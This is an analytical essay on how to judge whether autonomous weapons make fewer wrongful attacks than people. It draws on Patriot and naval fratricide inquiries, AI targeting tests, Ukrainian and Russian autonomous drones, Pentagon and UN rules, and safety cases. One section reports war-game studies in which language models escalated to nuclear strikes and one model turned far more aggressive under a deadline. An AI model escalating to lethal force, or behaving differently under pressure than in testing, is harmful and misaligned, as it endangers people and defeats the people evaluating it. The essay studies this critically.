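### What a fair human benchmark would need

Figures from the NATO campaign come closer to a human benchmark than most public data because they include both the harm done and how much force was used. Aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties and released 23,614 munitions. About 500 civilians died in 90 incidents, and twelve of those incidents caused nearly two-thirds of the deaths. That is roughly one fatal incident for every 116 strike sorties and one civilian death for every 47 munitions.

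The rate of wrongful engagements would be about 1 in 116 sorties if every incident that killed a civilian counted as wrongful, and zero if only incidents that the ICTY committee thought required criminal investigation counted. Neither figure is the actual rate. The first standard is too strict because some attacks that kill civilians are lawful, and the second is too lenient because an attack can be a serious mistake without being a crime.

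Descriptions of a whole campaign are even less useful. *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) notes that a commander called the war against ISIS the most precise air campaign in history, although credible reporting confirmed that coalition air strikes had killed thousands of civilians. Both could be true, since a bomb can land where its crew aimed and still hit the wrong building. The ratio of civilians to combatants killed isn't enough either, because the law requires each attack to be assessed on what the attacker could reasonably have known, as the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026) explains.

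A fair benchmark would give soldiers and the weapon the same mix of people and situations, the same information, and the same chance to wait. Enemies would need time to adapt to both. Reviewers would apply one standard without knowing whether a person or a machine had made each decision. They should not know how the attack turned out, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless. They would record missed combatants as well as wrongful attacks, and report the cases on which they disagreed.

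An army could do much of this in a staged exercise, where it knows who is playing a civilian. But soldiers in an exercise aren't afraid of dying, so the exercise would probably understate how often they make the mistakes that Arkin attributes to fear and anger. Combat records include those mistakes, but often lack reliable information about who the victims were and what would have happened if the soldiers had held fire. Using both sources would be better than relying on either alone, provided that the army published its assumptions about how exercises differ from combat.

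The result also depends on which soldiers the weapon is compared with. A weapon might do better than an exhausted platoon under fire but worse than a rested drone operator with a lawyer in the room. If it would replace the drone operator, it should be compared with the drone operator.

None of the public figures here meets these conditions. Armed forces may have better records that they haven't released. Without a fair benchmark, an army could still set a limit on wrongful engagements and test whether a weapon stays below it, but could not show that the weapon makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace.

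## The record of weapons that select their own targets

Armed forces have used automated air defences in combat for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of the mistakes. The best-documented case is the American Patriot system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and uses software to classify them. Its main purpose in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which have nobody aboard, but Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

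### How Patriot crews mistook two aircraft for missiles

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot missile destroyed it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's software used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, because many types were in use around the world. The descending Tornado met those criteria, and the battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them.

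The Patriot crew sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, so they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew lacked a wider view of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry named seven other contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training and the rules of engagement.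 Both inquiries found that the crew had followed those rules.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also took the aircraft for a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three groups more confident. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot. The batteries' reports did not independently confirm each other, because both batteries were of the same type and were watching the same aircraft.

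### Two mistakes in 11 engagements, or in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Including the two aircraft, there were 11 reported engagements, of which two were wrongful.

| Measure of exposure | Amount | Rate of wrongful engagement |
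|---|---|---|
| Reported engagements | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Allied flights | about 41,000 | about 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of allied aircraft by Patriot units | millions | 1 in a million or less |

All three rates describe the same two mistakes, so a manufacturer could accurately quote the last and a critic the first. The flights outnumbered the threatening missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even rare misclassifications made up a large share of the attacks, as in the hypothetical town with few combatants.

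The rates are also uncertain because they are based on only two mistakes. The 95% interval for the share of engagements that were wrongful runs from 2% to 52%. For flights, it runs from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700, assuming the mistakes were independent. Many flights may never have come near a Patriot, and the Board's full report is classified, so the number of flights actually at risk could be quite different.

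The record against missiles is better. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot batteries held fire on six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land. Holding fire on a missile that will land harmlessly is a correct decision that a count of interceptions would not include.

The Board described Patriot's operation as "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. But people had approved the launch at the Tornado and ordered the one at the F/A-18, so neither case is a clear test of a weapon with authority to use lethal force. The two cases show how badly people can check software when they have a minute to decide and have been trained to trust it.

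### Errors by people with good information

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of an American cruiser had made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly. US Navy investigators later found that its recordings showed the aircraft climbing throughout and sending a civilian identification code. But sailors told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and one reported a code associated with Iranian fighters. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain authorised the missile launch that killed all 290 people on board.

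The Patriot crew accepted their software's wrong classification, while the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data. An operator helps only if they can recognise the software's errors and don't introduce too many of their own. Software on the *Vincennes* could have saved everyone on the airliner, without any authority to attack, by blocking fire on a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civilian code.

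Crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both airmen survived. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* lists causes that investigators found, including too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people didn't challenge the decision strongly enough.

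Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported soon afterwards that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible, in which case the mistake was probably a pilot's. These cases show that leaving the decision to a human doesn't guarantee the right target, but they don't provide a human error rate for comparison, because nobody has published how many aircraft the same crews correctly left alone.

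### Tests of target recognition

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test of an experimental targeting program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90% was the program's own confidence in its answers. Nobody had measured it as an accuracy rate, though people often cite the test as one in which a system thought to be 90% accurate turned out to be 25% accurate.

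The difference matters because an army could have measured a true accuracy of 90% and then seen it fall, but this program's confidence was wrong for the images it was analyzing. Simpson blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should keep working on such software. The account doesn't include the number of images, so the 25% is only a rough figure for one program.

Maven, a larger system that Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to identify possible targets. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. On those figures, Maven made about two and a half times as many errors. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The report includes no figure for analysts in those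 conditions, but their accuracy would presumably fall too. Maven may also have improved since then.

Results from the past two years are less precise. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from a Washington think tank, reports that drones' target recognition now works at an average of 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres, and at up to 2 km in ideal conditions. It also says the software can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive people. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets in the open. Euromaidan Press quoted a pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting. He called it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles.

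CSIS relied on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, and neither Matviyuk nor the pilot gave test data. Their accounts may all be right about different software and different parts of the front. But software that misses a camouflaged tank fails to attack, and the most important figure for lethal authority is how often it marks a civilian as a target. None of these accounts includes that figure.

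In a 2025 Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense reported that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The tools may still have been useful, because a staff officer can discard a bad plan, but an autonomous weapon that acted on the first plan would need a far lower error rate than these tools.

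### A wrong target that recognition software would not have caught

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside the base's walls. People briefed on early findings told CNN that US Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school.

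American forces were using Maven, in which Anthropic's Claude helped rank targets, and they struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Members of Congress asked whether AI had picked the school. Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame for giving the platform outdated data. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought the missile had flown to the coordinates it was given. On these accounts, the missile did not select its own target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that some targeting experts want more AI in the process, such as an automatic check of target lists against public maps. Such a check could have flagged the school for a person to review.

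The number of targets hit in the war is public, but wrongful strikes can be counted only if someone investigates. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. With so few investigators, a fall in confirmed mistakes would be weak evidence that fewer had occurred.

### What hit rates in Ukraine measure

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine rely on a pilot to select the target, a vehicle or a person, on a screen. Software then steers the drone through the last stretch, when jamming is likely to cut the radio link. CSIS's interviewees reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units that had needed eight or nine drones per target could often manage with one or two, which is roughly consistent with those percentages. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s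 AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives preliminary data from one brigade, where a $70 module from the company The Fourth Law raised the hit rate from 20% to 80%.

AI-enhanced drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them and built nearly two million drones in all. Trench Art reports that AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026. The hit-rate figures come largely from the companies and units involved, and CSIS notes that a hit can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. But loose definitions alone can't explain a fourfold improvement.

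A drone's hit rate measures how often it reaches the target the pilot chose, not whether the pilot chose well. Suppose pilots pick a wrong target in 1 launch in 50, or 20 times in 1,000 launches. At a hit rate of 15%, about 3 of those 20 wrong targets are hit, and at 75%, about 15 are. Wrongful hits make up 2% of all hits in both cases, and the more accurate drones also hit five times as many proper targets. But unless the army launches fewer drones, the number of wrongful hits rises fivefold. Greater accuracy could also save bystanders who would have died from misses, and nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two effects.

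People usually still decide whether to attack. CSIS found in 2025 that engagement decisions were still "squarely in the human domain", and every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times in 2026 said it left the final decision to an operator. CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* concluded that nobody had fielded a drone that could do everything from navigation to choosing and striking a target on its own, though Russia's V2U had come closest.

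### Drones that reportedly chose their own targets

There are at least two reported exceptions. One took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, and became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode" that attacked without human oversight. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards. Tom's Hardware reported the losses as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed.

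Even if every detail is right, this was a very small test. If all ten drones attacked and none attacked wrongly, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrongful engagement would still be 26%. The test could also provide little evidence that the drones can distinguish enemy soldiers from other people, since Kokhanovskyy's summary was "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If only enemy soldiers were in the area, a drone that attacked anything that moved would have had a perfect record.

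In the other case, a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men, on 6 July 2026. It flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian officials and drone experts believed people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, where it would choose its exact target, probably a propane tank.

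The evidence for autonomy, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), is fairly good. The drones had cameras but no antennas to receive an operator's signal, and the group of about six transmitted nothing. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage. The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so they could examine the terrain images it used to navigate and its code for recognising targets. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones of the same kind, and Nvidia confirmed the computer model from their photographs. But the published evidence about the fatal drone comes from Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war.

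Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, is not convinced that this drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people had already chosen the station and decided that the drone should attack gas tanks. His doubt is partly about how much a weapon must decide for itself to count as fully autonomous. A weapon that picks one tank from several makes only a very limited selection.

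The deaths are poor evidence about the software's ability to recognise targets. Local officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps and fuel tanks at petrol stations. If so, people chose a civilian target, and the attack would have been wrongful even if the software had recognised the tank perfectly. The drone also missed whatever it was aiming at. If the software was looking only for fuel tanks, it did not have to distinguish civilians from anyone else nearby, and more accurate recognition would not have protected them.

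Ukrainian officials say that since May Russia has tested drones in Zaporizhzhia that select their own targets, and Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths. Neither side's failure rate can be calculated, because nobody has published how many of these drones each side has launched or what they all hit. A drone with no radio link also can't send back video of what it attacked.

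### Language models in simulated crises

There is no combat record for a language model that decides on its own when to use force, but researchers have tested language models in simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model play eight nations over 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes, most often with a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

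Those models are long out of date. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games in all. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and far more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

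The change under a deadline is the most useful finding for anyone thinking of giving a model authority over force, because a tester who had run only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 cautious. The 95% figure is harder to interpret. The models had only the information in the game, where nuclear weapons were moves in a contest to win. A person playing it might also use them, since nobody dies, and Payne's games had no human players for comparison. Because the same three models played all 21 games, the games also amount to far fewer than 21 independent trials of AI in general. The results are good evidence that training against harmful answers does not reliably produce restraint in a war game, but weak evidence about what a model would do with real weapons.

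A crisis game also tests whether a model playing a president will escalate a war, whereas an autonomous drone over a town has to decide whether a particular man is a fighter.

### Which uses have a record

Missile defense has a small but usable record. In 2003 Patriot batteries engaged every missile they needed to, and the main danger was to nearby aircraft. An army could reasonably use that record to justify automatic fire at incoming missiles in airspace it knows is empty of aircraft, but not in crowded airspace. There is also a record for drones that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen, but it covers only their effectiveness.

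Some older weapons select targets with people in them. Sparrow mentions the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects an air-defence radar and then crashes into it, and an American anti-ship missile that picks the most valuable ship in a group. Both look for objects that civilians seldom operate, which is much easier than telling fighters from civilians. They have been in service for years, but calculating their failure rate would require a count of their attacks and of what they hit. For weapons that pick out individual people, the public record amounts to one unconfirmed test with ten drones.

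## What evidence the rules on autonomous weapons require

A new weapon has no combat record, so the people who approve it have to rely on other evidence. American rules require realistic tests before an autonomous weapon enters service, and international law requires many states to review its legality, but neither sets a maximum failure rate.

### What the Pentagon's directive asks for

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires developers to check a weapon's hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries, stays within the time and area its commander intended, and is robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences. If the weapon can't complete an attack within those limits, it must stop or get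 input from an operator. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI in the weapon, which would help if an enemy found a way to fool it.

The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys, jamming and other enemy action, which a driving record leaves out. A developer therefore can't excuse a wrongful attack by saying that the enemy tricked the software.

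The directive sets no numerical thresholds for risk or reliability. Developers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which the directive distinguishes from avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is sensible, but someone has to choose the acceptable level. The directive requires the Pentagon's head of research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for both. An official could accept 300 trials without a failure or insist on 30,000.

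The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. An engagement can be wrongful without clearly meeting this definition. If a commander sent a drone to attack every man in a street, the attack on the civilians among them would be wrongful but arguably intended. A test that counted only unintended engagements would miss these deaths, although the directive separately requires commanders to obey the law of war.

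### Who checks the evidence

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before the weapon enters service. The reviewers have to verify different things each time:

| Subject | Before development | Before service |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed reliability in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
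| Mistakes | The design takes account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets | Tests have shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Later changes | No requirement to have monitoring in place yet | Someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

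The directive requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the original approval covered. A driverless taxi differs from a weapon in all five respects. Reviewers could still consider the taxi's record, but it would be odd to give it much weight when even a weapon's own approval doesn't carry over after such a change.

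Some weapons must be tested but don't need the senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. They also include weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator can intervene and the targets are objects, not people.

The first exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves but reportedly leave the final decision to an operator. It also gives a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones could then hunt for individual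 tanks and still count as semi-autonomous. If they could, the army would be using them for a harder task without the senior review that an autonomous weapon needs.

### Waivers and the missing revision

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate section on testing, so the developer would apparently still have to test the weapon. But senior officials would no longer have to confirm that the tests had taken place or were good enough.

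Section 1061 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice has to describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last, but it doesn't have to include test results. A weapon could reach the front and the enemy could adapt to it before the committees heard about the waiver.

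The duty to notify Congress also applies to any successor to the directive, and one may be coming. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to a Washington Post report summarised in 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese news article. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has finished the revision or changed the testing requirements.

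NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defense official who says that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". If that means a person approves each attack, the 2023 text does not require it. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability. Prioritizing reliability may not prevent wrongful attacks that nobody discovers.

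A Senate version of this year's defense bill would put some of the testing rules into law. According to NOTUS, it would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. This would give the committees some of the evidence that the waiver notice leaves out.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 treaty Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls these weapons reviews a legal obligation for many states. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the Pentagon's directive also requires legal reviews.

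Article 36 doesn't specify any tests. Lawyers reviewing a rifle mostly need to know what its bullets do, because the soldier selects the target. If the weapon selects the target, they also need to know how often it selects the wrong one and in what conditions. The review can therefore be only as good as the tests behind it. The lawyers might well find a weapon lawful over open sea but unlawful in a town, much as Waymo's cars may drive only in certain areas and weather.

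Negotiators have also not settled when a change to the software should lead to another review. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript of a meeting in September 2026, records that France listed reviews of modified weapons and the technical details of testing among the questions still open. The American delegate agreed that negotiators needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications. If engineers retrain a weapon every few weeks, the question of when to repeat the review could matter more than the first review.

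### What negotiators removed in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and works by consensus. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting the elements of a possible agreement. The July 2026 draft would have been more specific about evidence than Article 36. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft included testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable.

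In January, Human Rights Watch complained that negotiators had deleted a sentence similar to the second requirement from an earlier draft. The idea was back in the text by July and gone again in September.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, covers the next-to-last day of the talks. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not accept the paragraph's wording as agreed terms in the law of war, but said many others considered the paragraph very important. The American delegate thought the draft was a good enough basis for further work, and said the main remaining task was to ensure it stated the law accurately and did not present other ideas as legal principles.

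Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported the next day that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a later and fuller Washington Post account, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They removed the requirement for "predictable" and "reliable" operation, and another for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. Neither government answered its questions.

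Other evidence supports most of this account. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, and confirms that the final version does not mention predictability or reliability. In the United Nations transcript, Austria complains that a few delegations introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regrets the loss of practical guidance on human judgement and control. Neither country names those responsible. The evidence for the deletions is therefore very good, but the claim about who made them depends more on the Post's sources, the diplomats who spoke to Reuters, and Human Rights Watch.

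The deleted provision on people seems to have been weaker than a requirement for human approval of each attack. Under it, an officer could have reviewed a list of targets in the morning and left the timing of the attacks to the weapon.

Russia told the September meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It argued that such weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States also holds that existing law provides a framework, and Le Poidevin reports that it prefers something closer to guidelines than a binding treaty.

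These arguments against new international obligations don't imply that reliability is unimportant. The Pentagon's directive lists "reliable" among its principles for AI. But existing law doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so states that rely on it alone will each decide for themselves.

Keeping the deleted wording would not have solved this problem either, because "adequately" is no more precise than "sufficient confidence". Predictability is also not the same as safety, since a drone that attacks everyone it sees is very predictable.

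The final report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. Its definition of an autonomous weapon also seems broader than the Pentagon's. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended it to do. A drone that could choose its own targets might therefore count as autonomous even if its operators always chose its targets themselves.

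At the review conference in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating binding rules, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported this or were open to it. Major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked this, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while activists saw it as another two years of delay. The convention still has no binding rule on what tests an autonomous weapon must pass.

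### How a safety case would organise the evidence

A reviewer who finds "sufficient confidence" too vague could ask for a *safety case*, which states a claim about a system, gives the argument for it and lists the evidence for each step. Engineers use safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and rail. The format makes it easier to see gaps that a thick file of test reports can hide, such as the lack of any test in which the enemy uses decoys.

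The claim might be that a weapon will attack fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the people or aircraft it should leave alone. The argument could have five steps:

1. The army knows the conditions in which it will use the weapon.
2. The weapon recognises targets correctly in those conditions.
3. It still does so when an enemy tries to fool it.
4. It stops, or a person can stop it, if something goes wrong.
5. The army will find out about mistakes once the weapon is in use.

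Moderate doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the claim. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five steps, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%.

The available evidence can differ widely between weapons. At one end of the range is a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles and that a sailor can switch off. At the other is a drone that searches a town and selects people to attack.

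| Step in the argument | Ship's gun | Drone in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions: obtainable | Radar recordings of normal air traffic | Maps and video of the town |
| Conditions: missing | Air traffic during a major battle | The share of people who are fighters, which can change daily |
| Recognition: obtainable | Firing at target missiles, and tests on passing aircraft with the gun disabled | Exercises with actors playing fighters and civilians |
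| Recognition: missing | Enough examples of damaged friendly aircraft | Correct answers for real people in a war |
| Enemy: obtainable | Tests with decoys, jamming and unusual flight paths | Tests with disguises, decoys and red teams |
| Enemy: missing | Missiles and tricks that the navy hasn't seen | Tricks that fighters will invent after seeing the drone |
| Stopping: obtainable | Timed drills with the crew | Tests of time limits, area limits and the recall signal |
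| Stopping: missing | How well a tired crew would react in seconds | What happens when jamming cuts the radio link |
| Monitoring: obtainable | Radar logs, and reports of missing aircraft | Video from the drone, if it can send any |
| Monitoring: missing | Some near misses | Wrongful attacks that nobody investigates |
| Driving data could fill | Nothing | Part of the recognition test on civilians |

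### The ship's gun

A navy can test how well the gun's software recognizes targets without firing the gun. It connects the software to the radar on ships at sea, disables the gun, and records every time the software would have fired. Flight records and the crew's observations then show what each object was.

If 20 ships each tracked 50 aircraft a day, they would collect 30,000 cases in 30 days. If the gun would not have fired in any of them, the rule of three would put its error rate below 1 in 10,000. The bound would be higher if several ships tracked the same aircraft. Even at 1 in 10,000, a fleet that met 1,000 aircraft a day could make a wrongful attack about every ten days. The navy would need a much longer trial, or a rule that crews switch on automatic fire only when they expect an attack.

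The main gap is in unusual flights, such as that of the Tornado that a Patriot crew mistook for a missile in 2003, because weeks of ordinary traffic might include none. A navy could stage such flights by having pilots repeatedly approach at different speeds and angles, with their transponders off and the gun disabled.

The gun also has a fairly simple job. Its designers can make it ignore anything that is too slow or not heading for the ship, which would rule out many aircraft. An enemy might learn to disguise a missile so that the gun doesn't fire, but would have more trouble making an airliner behave like a missile. Surprises would remain possible, but most of the evidence for this safety case can be gathered at a reasonable cost.

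### The drone that selects people

An army could test the drone the same way, flying it unarmed over a town and recording whom it would have attacked. But investigators would have no equivalent of flight plans to help them identify people on a street. They might identify a few of the people the drone selected, but they would seldom know the status of everyone it didn't select.

Exercises solve that problem because the organisers know who is playing a civilian. Suppose 300 actors each appear 100 times in different scenes, and the drone never selects a civilian in 30,000 sightings. Sightings of the same actor may be correlated. If that correlation were 0.2, the 30,000 sightings would count as only about 1,440 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1 in 480. In a town where 1 person in 100 is a fighter, an error rate at that bound would still mean that about one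 in six of the people the drone selected were civilians.

Hiring more actors would help, but their behaviour would still be staged, so the organisers would have to think of every way a wounded fighter might try to surrender or a frightened civilian might look like an attacker. Even if the system recognised everyone correctly, someone would still have to decide how many bystanders' deaths are acceptable, and experts disagree widely on that.

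The ICRC would not allow such a drone. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because fighters may be wounded or surrendering. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit others to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Other objects can stop being military targets, as when a civilian bus carries troops but returns to ordinary use before the attack. The proposal matches the difference in evidence between the drone and a ship's missile defences fairly well, because an incoming missile remains a military target throughout its flight.

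### What driving data could add

Recordings from a driverless taxi's cameras might fill part of one gap in the table, though its crash rate would not fill any. The cars film huge numbers of pedestrians in American cities, almost none of whom are fighters in a war. If developers ran the drone's recognition software on those recordings, they could count almost every selection it made as an error without investigating anyone. They could easily find 30,000 different people in the recordings, which would be hard to do with actors.

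This test would be useful for rejecting bad software, since a program that classified dozens of commuters as fighters would clearly be unfit for a town at war. But a program that classified none as fighters would have passed only an easy test, because few commuters carry rifles, wear old army jackets or run from explosions. It might also be unable to recognise fighters at all, and the recordings couldn't reveal that. Taxi cameras also look along the street, while a drone's usually look down, so the developers would have to show that the change of angle made no difference.

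## Whether reliability is enough to justify authority to kill

Suppose an army has solved every testing problem, and in realistic trials against enemies who had time to adapt, an autonomous weapon made half as many wrongful engagements as the soldiers it would replace. The argument would then depend on premise 4, that people may give authority to a decision-maker that is more reliable than they are.

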